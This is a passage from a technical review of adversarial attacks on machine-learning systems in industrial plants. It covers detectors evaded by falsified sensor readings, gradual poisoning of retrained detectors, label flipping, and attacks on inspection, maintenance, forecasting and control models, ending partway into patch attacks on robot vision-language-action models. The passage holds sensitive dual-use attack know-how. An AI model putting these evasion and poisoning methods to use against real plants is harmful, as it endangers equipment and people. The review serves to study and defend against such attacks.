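Erba and colleagues assume that the physical attack is already under way and that the attacker falsifies readings as they travel from the PLCs to the central SCADA system, which feeds the detector. At each time step, their white-box attack picks the sensor with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best one and moves on to the next sensor. The black-box attacker uses the autoencoder described earlier, which is trained on recorded normal data and turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

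The table shows recall for different levels of access. The detector is an autoencoder unless the column says otherwise.

| Readings the attacker can falsify | BATADAL, white-box | BATADAL, black-box | BATADAL, LSTM detector, black-box | BATADAL, convolutional detector, black-box | WADI, white-box | WADI, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| All (43 or 82) | 14% | 14% | 12% | 18% | 7% | 31% |
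| Best 20 | 22% | 38% | 34% | 39% | 7% | 41% |
| Best 10 | 22% | 35% | 29% | 38% | 8% | 32% |
| Best 4 | 35% | 49% | 38% | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Those of one PLC | 34% | 34% | not reported | not reported | 12% | 36% |

The rows marked "best" overstate the attacker's strength, because the researchers picked the readings that their unrestricted attacks had changed most often. The last row is more realistic, since an intruder in a single pumping station might control only one PLC. With that control, the white-box attacker cut recall on WADI from 68% to 12%. When the black-box attacker could read and change only that PLC's sensor readings, recall fell to 39% on BATADAL and 45% on WADI.

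Replaying old readings, the easiest method, worked at least as well as either of the others when the attacker controlled every reading, with the detector's recall at 0% on BATADAL and 7% on WADI. When the attacker could replay only 20 readings, replay made detection more likely. Recall rose to 93% and 87%, far above its level without any falsification, because the old readings did not match the live ones.

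Recall in this table counts time steps, not attacks. A recall of 14% could mean that the detector missed most of the attacks entirely, or that it raised a brief alarm during nearly all of them. In the second case, operators who respond to the first alarm might still stop most of the attacks.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed, where it received 62 sensor readings every ten seconds. They caused five anomalies lasting 1 to 22 minutes by manipulating the plant's actuators. The detector caught four of them when the readings were unaltered, and none when either attack altered them. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled all 62 sensors, and they simulated the falsification. The trial therefore shows that false readings can be computed fast enough for a working plant, but it did not test whether an intruder could replace 62 readings on the plant's network.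 The black-box method took about five milliseconds per step. The white-box method took 0.6 seconds on average on the recorded WADI data, where readings arrive once a second, and would probably have missed that deadline at times.

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, applied a stricter standard to SWaT data, counting an attack as hidden only if it raised no alarm. Their detector, an LSTM network with cumulative sums, was about as accurate as the better published ones. The false readings again went only to the detector. The attacker knew the detector and could forecast everything the plant would do except random sensor noise.

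| Signals the detector monitors | Attacks detected, out of 34 | Of these, hidden by false readings | Average number of signals falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flow and level sensors | 24 | 23 | 2.87 |
| 26 sensors, pumps and valves | 29 | 27 | 3.74 |

In one case, falsifying a single level sensor hid an attack that had raised alarms on four sensors, because the false level also changed the network's predictions for the other three. Replaying recorded data required falsifying about ten signals on average and failed to hide six of the 29 attacks.

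The three failures of the main method came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data, only 15 of the 27 sets of false readings for the larger group of signals still worked against it. An attacker who knew everything about a detector except its exact parameters would therefore have failed almost half the time.

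The cumulative sums didn't protect this detector, although they had protected the tank in the earlier trial. The limit on hidden drift holds only if the prediction is based on accurate information, such as which valves are open. An attacker who can falsify that information can change the prediction.

An earlier paper by the same team, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, showed this in a preliminary example with one SWaT tank. The flow and level readings stayed accurate while the tank was being overfilled. The attacker falsified only the reported states of the valve and pumps, so that the network predicted the rising water as normal. Both cumulative sums stayed below their thresholds until the falsification stopped, then rose sharply. A plain high-level alarm would probably have caught this attack, since the level reading was correct.

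### When they also reach the controller

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their attacker also has full knowledge of the detector, but the detector and the PLC receive the same false readings. They consider this more practical because sensors are often spread over a large area, while the PLC sits in a guarded building. An intruder might find it easier to replace or recalibrate a remote sensor than to control the plant's internal network.

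Researchers took 18 attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed that relied on false sensor readings and searched for altered versions that would not raise an alarm. In one attack, a tank's reported level was far too high, which would make the PLC let the tank run dry. The search succeeded against a convolutional network that modelled only this level. The reported level stayed high, and the network's prediction followed it closely. When the researchers added one more signal to the model, the search again found readings that raised no alarm, but these would no longer have emptied the tank.

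Autoencoders gave the same result. For some attacks, the search failed even against a model of a single signal. When Kravchik and Shabtai limited the changes to 0.05 on their scale, the search failed every time. They conclude that the laws of physics make such detectors harder to fool than image classifiers.

An attacker who falsifies level readings to overfill a tank will find it hard to hide the attack. The PLC runs the pump only while the reported level is low. If that level stays low for too long while the pump runs, a detector that monitors both signals will raise an alarm. If the reported level rises as it should, the PLC soon stops the pump, which ends the attack.

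Altering abnormal readings until a classifier accepts them can turn them into harmless ones, a problem that Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) tried to address in *VAASI*. Their attack targets a neural network trained on labelled WADI attacks. It changes only the readings that most affect the network's classification, and copies pump and valve states from similar normal data so that no valve is recorded as, for example, 0.4 open.

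The attack then runs the altered readings through a random forest trained on the same labelled data. If the forest classifies them as normal, the attack changes more values until the forest classifies them as abnormal again. In one example, it lowered a pressure value from 4.15 to 2.65 on the standardised scale. The network classified about 86% of the altered attack samples as normal when the change to each reading was limited separately, but only 5.4% when the limit applied to the sum of all the changes.

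The random forest is a poor test of whether altered readings would cause physical damage, because it checks whether they resemble recorded attacks, not whether they would make a PLC open a valve or drain a tank. The check is also unnecessary if the attacker controls the equipment in some other way, because the attack can then do harm even if the readings look normal. Perales Gómez and colleagues identified a real weakness in earlier work, but their experiment can't show how many of their altered readings would have caused damage.

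### Why the experiments disagree

Zizzo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where the false readings go. It is easier to hide damage that is already happening than to use the same false readings to both cause damage and hide it.

Both situations are realistic. The intruder at the Israeli food producer reprogrammed the controllers and didn't need false readings to open the valves. If that plant had used a learned detector, the intruder would have faced the easier problem, provided they could also change the readings sent to the detector. An attacker who has tampered only with a remote sensor faces the harder problem.

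An attacker can sometimes cause damage even when the PLC and the detector receive the same false reading. In the overflow trial by Urbina and colleagues, the false level also went to both, and the tank overflowed without setting off the memoryless alarm. The reported level rose slightly too slowly, so it reached the stopping point late, and the small repeated errors added up until they used up the tank's spare height. Kravchik and Shabtai started from recorded SWaT attacks, which nobody had designed to be slow enough to escape their detector. They acknowledge that other attacks might succeed and that they could not test how the real plant would respond.

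Kravchik and Shabtai's search may also have missed solutions. An LSTM or convolutional detector predicts the next reading from the previous ones, so each false reading also changes the prediction that the next one has to match. Zizzo and colleagues found that following the gradient could therefore make the residuals larger, and in one case the best step was in the opposite direction. They got good results only with an optimiser that tries different step sizes before each move. Kravchik and Shabtai used gradient steps with an adjustable size, which may not have been enough. This is only a possible explanation, because Zizzo and colleagues didn't try to deceive the PLC.

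More tests on recorded data can't resolve this, because inserting a false reading into old data can't switch off a pump. The 2026 benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues has the same limitation as the older studies. A convincing test would take a slow attack designed for a particular learned detector, send the same false readings to the PLC on a real testbed, and measure the actual water levels.

Until then, it is safest to assume that an attacker with enough time can hide a slow drift from either kind of detector. Plant owners can make this harder by connecting the detector to the same sensor signals as the PLC, so that the attacker can't send the detector a separate set of readings. The damage a slow drift causes depends on the equipment. A tank with 40 cm of spare height may give operators hours to notice, while the pH in the testbed reached a damaging level within minutes.

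## Can a detector be corrupted while it is learning?

Engineers retrain many detectors on recent data. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies part of that data and can use it to poison the detector gradually, as described earlier.

### Why detectors need retraining

Pumps wear out, sensors lose their calibration, and water demand changes with the seasons. Plants also remove or replace devices, which the detector in *iADCPS* (2025) is designed to handle. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that a detector trained on 2015 recordings from the SWaT testbed did worse on later ones. Recalibrating the detector with 2017 data kept its false-alarm rate steady in 2019, but it could no longer detect anomalies properly. The paper gives changes to the testbed as a suspected cause and calls retraining the most reliable option.

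Nobody can check every reading that goes into a new training set, so a common shortcut is to treat everything that raised no alarm as normal. An attacker can exploit this to poison the training data. Suppose a detector expects a tank level of 0.70 at a certain time of day and raises an alarm if the reported level is more than 0.20 away. The attacker wants to report 0.40, so that the PLC overfills the tank, but that would raise an alarm, so the attacker first reports 0.52, which doesn't. If retraining moves the expected level halfway towards the false one, it becomes 0.61. The attacker then reports 0.43, and the next retraining moves the expected level to 0.52. A report of 0.40 is now only 0.12 away and raises no alarm.

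The attacker can't go much further, because a true reading of 0.70 is now 0.18 from the expected level, and another step like the last would make true readings trigger false alarms. With a single expected level, the false and true readings can be at most 0.40 apart, twice the alarm limit, without either triggering an alarm. A neural network can learn to predict a low level in some circumstances and a high one in others, but the attacker has to train it to do this without disturbing its other predictions.

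### From failure to success

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, tested this kind of attack on autoencoders. Their attacker controls one sensor, sends the same false readings to the PLC and the detector, and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. They tried two ways of making the poison:

- **Interpolation** moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack, and takes smaller steps when one would raise an alarm.
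- **The gradient method** calculates how a change in the poison would alter the trained model, and through it the residual during the planned attack. This requires retracing the training process backwards, so it is much slower.

In the simplest tests, on artificial wave-shaped signals, both methods could hide false readings up to 0.4 away from the true ones. That is twice the detector's threshold of 0.2, as in the tank example. Reaching 0.4 took more poisoned data than there was genuine training data.

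Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks that falsify sensor readings on SWaT. They expected poisoning to fail for the full-strength attacks, so they scaled the attacks down. After poisoning, four of the reduced attacks raised no alarm on a detector that monitored two signals. One of the four had been too small to raise an alarm even before the poisoning, and it failed when they lowered the alarm threshold. The other three failed when the detector monitored two more signals. They conclude that these detectors strongly resist poisoning.

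A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same two methods in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021). They rebuilt seven of the ten attacks and tested each on autoencoders with four different window lengths. Each poison sample was a stretch of false readings long enough to cover the signal's normal cycle.

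| Method | Window of 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | Samples needed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 7 of 7 hidden | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 39 |
| Gradient method | 6 of 7 hidden | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 to 21 |

Interpolation therefore succeeded in 25 of 28 settings and the gradient method in 20.

The 2021 paper doesn't mention the earlier result. The methods hardly changed, so the tests probably explain why the results differ. In 2020, the researchers used the recorded attacks, whose false readings were often far outside the range of the training data. One reached 1.81 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. In 2021, they applied similar falsifications to recordings of normal operation, and no reading changed by more than the width of its normal range. They also trained the detector until its error was ten times smaller.

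The new result undermines the earlier advice to monitor more signals. In 2020, a detector monitoring four signals resisted two attacks on the same tank, even when they were scaled down, but in 2021 a detector monitoring the same four signals failed to resist them.

### A plant that reacts

Both studies used recordings, in which the plant can't react to a false reading. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers do react. It also tested attacks from BATADAL and WADI, where each method succeeded in seven of eight settings.

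In the chemical plant, the attacker falsified one sensor to force a shutdown elsewhere. All four attacks succeeded, after 4, 4, 5 and 11 poison samples. Three of them no longer raised any alarm, and the fourth raised one just before the shutdown, too late to help.

However, the attacker had to predict how the plant would respond. The controllers reacted to the poison as well as to the final attack, and their reactions could raise alarms on other sensors or shut the plant down too early. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict the plant's reactions and another to predict shutdowns. For one attack, the shutdown model's dataset contained 19,537 simulated cases. An intruder can't rehearse thousands of shutdowns on a working plant, so they would need a good simulator, and building one requires knowledge of the process. The gradient method was too unpredictable to use here.

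### How long would it take?

Each step of the poisoning works only after the detector has learned from the previous one, so the time needed depends mostly on how often the plant retrains the detector. In one timing test, Kravchik and colleagues fitted four poison samples into 63 hours of simulated operation. For that schedule to work, a real plant would have to retrain its detector several times in that period.

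If the detector were retrained weekly and the attacker added one sample each time, the attacks on the chemical plant would take one to three months, and the hardest successful SWaT attack would take nine. In the incidents described earlier, attackers spent an average of 185 days preparing, enough time to add 26 weekly samples. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The researchers allowed up to 300 rounds of calculation, which would take seven hours at the slowest speed they measured, 84 seconds a round.

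Retraining the detector less often is therefore a simple way to slow an attacker, but it then fits the plant less well. Keeping the schedule secret helps less, because an attacker can guess the longest likely interval and space out the poisoned data to match.

The researchers also found that lowering the detector's alarm threshold and using longer windows both made poisoning harder. Longer windows reduced the average F1 score on SWaT only from 0.846 to about 0.83. Running two autoencoders with different window lengths side by side worked better. On artificial signals, hiding one attack took 8 poison samples against the first autoencoder and 5 against the second, but 62 against both together. With weekly retraining, adding 62 samples would take more than a year. But these measures mainly delay an attacker. With no time limit, the researchers could make a detector accept almost any attack on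 the artificial signals.

All these results assume an attacker who knows the detector. The researchers reused the poison from 32 tests where the gradient method had succeeded, this time on detectors trained with other common algorithms. It worked in 13 tests with one algorithm and 9 with another. Poison from the two methods failed in all 70 attempts against a convolutional network, but it reduced that network's residuals about as much as the autoencoder's, so a failed poisoning can still weaken a detector.

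A frozen copy of an older model can reveal slow poisoning. Each weekly change may be too small to notice, but comparing the copy with the current model shows the total change. In the tank example, the copy would still predict 0.70 when the retrained model predicts 0.52. But a frozen copy can become unreliable, as the 2015 SWaT model did when the testbed changed. Engineers would therefore have to replace the copy from time to time, and investigate whether each large disagreement has a physical cause. Measuring the tank by hand could settle the question, but only while the sensor was reporting false values.

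### When the training data already contain attacks

Some plants train a detector once, on data exported from the historian. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if attack data labeled "normal" get into that export. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and added attack readings equal in number to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal ones. In another test, they added random noise to some of the normal readings, which did little harm. The table shows eight of the detectors.

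| Detector | How it judges new data | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds windows of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of similar training readings | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds single readings | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
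| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Simple linear summary of all the data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How common each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Even 1% contamination cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to about 0.34. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of attack data.

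This result is less surprising given how the researchers split the data. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they divided the readings at random between training and testing, so the mislabelled readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often only seconds apart. When tested on an attack reading, a nearest-neighbour detector would find an almost identical one labelled "normal" and raise no alarm. The experiment mainly shows that such detectors miss attacks they have already learned as normal. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle new ones.

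Corruption during learning is still a realistic danger. An intruder who spends months in a plant may try out a manipulation before the real attack. If nobody notices, the plant's data historian records the trial as normal operation, and the next detector is trained on it. The intruder has then poisoned the detector, and can do so without knowing anything about machine learning.

The stability of the simpler detectors also does not prove that they would resist deliberate poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and others in which poisoning distorted detectors based on principal component analysis, one of the most stable methods in the table.

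Trusted reference data would help here. The researchers used a clean, labelled set of normal and attack readings to choose each detector's threshold, and a collapse like this would almost certainly have shown up on it. A plant could run a similar set through its detector after every retraining to check that the detector still flags the attacks it flagged before. A plant without recorded attacks could use simulated ones. Normal data alone wouldn't be enough against the targeted poisoning described above, because Kravchik and colleagues designed it to leave normal data free of alarms.

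### Who could change the labels?

An attacker could also corrupt a detector that learns from labelled attacks by changing the labels and leaving the readings alone. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, tested this on a simulated water-chlorination plant. They flipped up to 70% of the labels in a set of 96,000 training records, about half of them from attacks.

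Randomly flipping labels did little damage until about half of them were wrong. Beyond that point, a model would be expected to fail because wrong labels outnumber right ones. Targeted flips, which changed the labels of the records farthest from the model's dividing line between normal and attack, did damage sooner. They mainly made the models miss attacks, while random flips mainly caused false alarms. Only these trends are usable, because the paper's exact counts appear unreliable. It reports that one model missed 11,993 attacks after random flipping, but this is exactly the number of normal records in the test set.

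Moradpoor and colleagues assume that the attacker can already edit the training data. In a plant, the attacker could be an engineer who labels incidents, a contractor who prepares the data, or an intruder with write access to the files. Flipping even 10% of the labels in this experiment means changing 9,600 records. An intruder with that much access might find it easier to raise the alarm threshold or replace the model, unless the plant protects those better than its training files.

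Honest mistakes probably cause more wrong labels than tampering does. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned times and carelessly merged exports. SWaT's labels have this problem too, as described earlier. Logging label changes and having a second person review them would guard against mistakes and tampering.

A plant that buys a trained detector also depends on the supplier's data, which it may not be able to inspect. Training a shared model across many sites gives attackers more ways to corrupt it. *Online AutoML* (2026), a paper on networks of connected devices, warns of this risk when a central server combines model updates from many devices. It cites research in which poisoned samples looked plausible enough to evade statistical checks. A buyer who can't examine the training data can still test each new version of the detector on trusted reference data before installing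 it.

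## What happens when the target inspects products, predicts failures or runs the process?

A detector only raises alarms, so an attacker who fools it still has to damage the plant in some other way. Other industrial models reject products, schedule repairs, forecast electricity demand or set valves and voltages. Their errors can do damage directly, so an attacker who causes one may not need to do anything else.

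### Passing defective products

An inspection model receives a camera image of each product and decides whether the product passes. If the model passes a defective product, it may reach a customer. If the model rejects good products, the factory wastes material and may have to stop the line. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) notes that defective samples are rare, so many of these models learn only from images of good products.

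*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) attacked a model that needs just a few such images. The model divides each new image into 1,024 patches and measures how much each differs from the most similar patch in the reference images. The defect score is the average of the largest 1% of these differences, so about ten strange patches are enough to fail a product.

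The attacker knows the model and can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3%. The attack lowers the scores of defective products and raises those of good ones. The table shows how often a random defective product scores higher than a random good one when the model has four reference images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Image collection | No attack | Attack | Attack on a defended model, by an attacker who knows the defence |
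|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 55.4% |

The attack therefore made the undefended model usually rank good products as worse than defective ones. A real attacker would probably alter only the images of defective products, since a sudden rise in rejected good ones would draw attention. The published scores, however, combine the effects of altering images of both good and defective products.

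To do this in a factory, the attacker would have to change the image on its way from the camera to the model. Anyone with that access could more easily substitute an old picture of a good product, or change "reject" to "pass". Marking the product itself would be a more useful attack, because a dishonest supplier could do it without breaking into the plant. Khan and Krawczyk leave such physical changes to future work. The four reference images are another weak point, because if one showed a defective product, the model would treat that defect as normal.

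### Hiding a machine's wear

A failure predictor estimates a machine's remaining useful life, or how long it can run before it fails. Plants use the estimate to repair machines when their condition requires it instead of at fixed intervals, and to decide which spare parts to stock, according to *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026). The predictor's inputs are sensor readings, so an attacker needs much the same access as for fooling a detector.

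*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested an attack on data from simulated jet engines, a standard benchmark for failure prediction. A neural network uses readings from the last 30 operating cycles to predict how many cycles an engine has left. An engine with fewer than 25 cycles left counts as in danger, and one with more than 60 counts as healthy. The attacker works out one small pattern of errors in advance and adds it to the readings every time, so there is nothing to calculate while the engine runs. The attack shifted the predictions by 65.3 cycles on average, and 70% of the predictions for healthy engines then led to a decision to repair immediately.

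Arunkumar and colleagues assume that an unnecessary repair costs $200 and a missed failure $50,000, so 250 false alarms would cost as much as one missed failure. To cause a missed failure, the attacker has to make a worn engine look healthy. Checking that each prediction falls within the physically possible range of 0 to 125 cycles doesn't prevent this, because predictions for healthy engines also fall within that range. With only that check, an attacker able to shift predictions by 65 cycles could hide 15% of the dangerous cases. This figure is based on the predictions the check would accept, and the researchers did not look for sensor readings that would produce them.

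A better check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life can't rise from one cycle to the next and should fall by at most one cycle. When the researchers compared each prediction with the last 30 accepted ones for the same engine, a single jump could no longer hide any dangerous case, and it could cause false alarms in only 4.6% of healthy ones. But an attacker who shifted the prediction a little at a time still caused false alarms in 64% of healthy cases, because each accepted false prediction became part of the history used to judge the next, much as each false level did in the slow tank attack.

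Unlike most sabotage, hiding wear requires no process knowledge and no commands to the equipment, because the machine eventually breaks by itself. Investigators would then find a part that really had worn out. But the attacker can't choose when the machine breaks, and a separate vibration switch might stop it first.

### Forecasts that depend on outside data

An attacker may be able to mislead a forecasting model without entering the plant's network. Electricity demand, for example, depends on the weather, and grid operators often get weather data from outside services.

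Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied what false weather data could do after a blackout. The operator reconnects customers in stages, and local generators have to match the demand at each stage. The plan relies on a model that forecasts demand from the previous 72 hours of demand and weather data. The attacker can't see inside the model but can query it. The attacker changes one weather value at a time to find the few that affect the forecast most, then falsifies only those. Each round takes 576 queries (two for each hourly value of four weather variables over 72 hours), which an operator could notice.

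The researchers simulated a network with 123 connection points, divided into four areas with their own generators. They falsified the forecasts for seven of the points.

| Area | False weather values needed | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack failed | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

The result for the fourth area is less alarming than it looks because the plan there had almost no margin. In the run that Chao and colleagues describe in detail, the plan failed because demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the expected 2,822, a difference of 0.8%. An error of 21 kilowatts had done no harm in the previous stage, when the generators had more room to adjust. Chao and colleagues assume that forecasts are accurate unless attacked, but in practice an ordinary forecasting error could probably have broken the same plan. The operator could also reconnect fewer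 customers at once, so 81% is closer to a worst case than to a likely outcome.

False forecasts can also cost a factory money. Some factories use price forecasts to schedule more of their electricity use for cheap hours. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, falsified the wind, solar and demand data behind a forecast of German prices. One attack made the forecast as wrong as possible. Another was meant to invert the day's price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap.

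The first attack produced forecasting errors two to three times as large but cost the factory less, because it tended to move all the day's forecast prices in the same direction. If a forecast is €50 too high for every hour, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, and the factory's schedule doesn't change.

Neither attack did much harm when the changes were small enough to escape notice. The factory kept about 90% of what it saved by planning around prices. The most flexible factory in the study saved 8.3% of its electricity costs, so the attack cost it less than 1% of its bill. The attacker had full knowledge of the forecasting model, which an outsider would rarely have.

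### When the model runs the process

Unlike a wrong verdict from a detector, a controller's output changes the water level, and the new level becomes part of the controller's next input. This feedback can correct an error or make it grow.

Suppose a controller tries to keep a tank at 100 cm. At each step, it adds or removes water in proportion to the gap between the target and the reported level. If the readings are true, the error *e* (actual level minus target) changes as follows:

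$$e_{t+1}=(1-g)\,e_t$$

Here *g* is how strongly the controller reacts. At 0.5, the controller halves the error at each step. Above 2, it overshoots by more than the original error, so the error grows.

Suppose a learned controller reacts with a strength of 0.5 to gaps of up to 10 cm, which were common in its training, and with a strength of 2.5 to larger gaps, which were rare. The table shows the actual level in centimetres after three kinds of false reading.

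| Step | One reading 8 cm too low | Every reading 8 cm too low | One reading 12 cm too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 130 |
| 2 | 102 | 106 | 55 |
| 3 | 101 | 107 | 167.5 |
| 4 | 100.5 | 107.5 | 0 (empty) |

The controller recovers from the first false reading by itself. When the error continues, the level settles 8 cm too high. In the last column, a single false reading empties the tank, although every later reading is true. A conventional controller could have the same fault, but an engineer could find the number 2.5 in its settings. In a neural network, no single setting reveals the fault, and tests under normal conditions would miss it.

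*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this build-up of errors as a difference between attacks on learned controllers and attacks on models that only classify. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulation, rewarding it for good results.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a controller of this kind in a simulated power network. The controller adjusts solar inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour to keep voltages within limits. Its inputs include the batteries' charge and its own previous settings, so one bad decision affects the next. The attacker knows the controller completely and can falsify voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage.

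Without an attack, there were 650 violations of the voltage limits in about 1,200 hourly steps. An attack that calculated the false readings in one step raised this to 3,000, and one that refined them in 20 steps raised it to 5,437. But the controller's overall score, which also counts energy losses and wear on equipment, was worse under the one-step attack.

These false readings were large, since grid voltages usually have to stay within about 5% of normal. A conventional regulator would also raise the voltage if a reading were 10% too low, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm is due to machine learning. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) simulated a chemical plant with conventional controllers, where false readings drove a reactor's pressure above 3,000 kilopascals, beyond its safety limit and high enough to risk an explosion.

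A learned controller may still make the attacker's work easier. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) argues that an attacker doesn't need the controller's parameters, only query access and the grid data it uses. The attacker could then find harmful readings by experiment, without understanding power systems. But the attacker would need a way to send those readings to the controller, and could often use the same access to mislead a conventional controller too.

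Learned controllers don't always do this badly. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested one that prevents overloaded power lines in a small simulated grid. When a program disturbed its inputs, the controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without the disturbance. The two experiments used different networks, disturbances and measures of harm, so they don't show which controller is more robust.

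### Damage that looks like ordinary wear

An attacker can also wear out equipment without fooling a model that runs or maintains it. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory plant where an ordinary PLC controls the mixing of liquids. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning to delay messages between the PLC and the equipment. One program chooses when to act and for how long, and another chooses which messages to hold back. The programs earn rewards for making the valves work more and for avoiding detection.

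The messages themselves are genuine. A valve that closes slightly late lets in too much liquid, which spoils the mixture, and the extra movements wear the valves out sooner. The researchers tested five neural networks meant to detect such interference. Recall fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge.

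The attacker in this experiment already sits between the PLC and the valves and could more simply hold a valve open, as the intruder at the Israeli food producer did. But the delays give the attacker time and an innocent explanation for the damage. They suit mixing, dosing and filtering, where normal variation can hide them. Pasikhani and colleagues expect them to be easier to notice in fast-moving machinery, where even a few milliseconds matter. Slow damage also gives the defenders more chances to catch the attack. An attacker without knowledge of the detector would have to evade it repeatedly for weeks or months, and a 28% loss in the detector's recall is unlikely to be enough.

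Sabotage of this kind is older than learned attackers. Stuxnet changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges by sending commands to their controllers, and Cary and Cebul describe the machines as failing without apparent cause. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on many of the machines used in uranium enrichment. Training a learned attacker also takes practice runs, so its owner would probably have to build a replica of the target first.

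## How can a robot's learned perception and control be misled?

A robot arm that packs car parts repeats a loop many times a minute. A camera takes a picture, perception software works out where the parts and the arm are, planning software chooses the next movement, and a motor controller turns the joints. If the picture causes the perception software to get a position wrong, the arm will move to the wrong place even though its motors work correctly, much as a false level reading made a correctly working PLC overfill the tank.

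### Where robots use learning

Autonomous vehicles use learned models to recognise other road users, and increasingly to predict their movements and plan a path. Mobile warehouse robots usually find their position by comparing laser scans or camera images with a stored map. Conventional software often plans their routes, while learned vision helps them recognise pallets and people. Most factory arms still repeat positions that an engineer taught them, but an arm that picks mixed items from a bin may use a learned model to choose its grip. Humanoids often rely on learned models to balance and handle objects.

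A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces most of this chain with one network. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs a movement. For an arm, this is usually seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, an early model that anyone can download, divides each number's range into 256 steps and picks one as a language model picks the next word. In a conventional system, an engineer can check whether the perception software found the bottle, but a VLA model may output only the movement, with no intermediate result to check.

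Factories are still testing such robots. In 2024, Mercedes-Benz was "exploring potential use cases" for Apollo, a humanoid from the US company Apptronik, according to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* describes a pilot at the carmaker's Berlin-Marienfelde site that also uses AI from Google DeepMind. Employees there taught the robots by remote control, and autonomous work was to follow, according to All About Industries' *Mercedes invests in humanoid robots*.

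In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This proof of concept shows that a learned model can do the work on a real line, but not that Mercedes depends on one to build cars. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, so a few failures caused by tampering could pass for ordinary mistakes.

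### Changing what the robot sees

An attacker can mislead a robot by altering the scene around it, without touching the robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which small changes to an object's shape made a robot's grip less stable and printed patches corrupted a robot's map and its estimate of its own position. Other researchers have interfered with cameras using projected light and lasers.

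A subtle change can be more useful to an attacker than a drastic one, which may only make the robot stop with an error message, doing little harm and drawing attention. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested altered images on general vision-language models that plan tasks for a robot arm. Its two attacks changed what the model perceived about one object and left the rest of the scene intact. They succeeded 64.5% and 68.8% of the time. Cruder attacks changed everything the model perceived, so it replied that the objects in its instructions were not on the table.

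Against a VLA model, the usual weapon is a printed patch. One common method searches for the patch *p* that pushes the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a-\hat a(x\oplus p)\rVert_2^2$$

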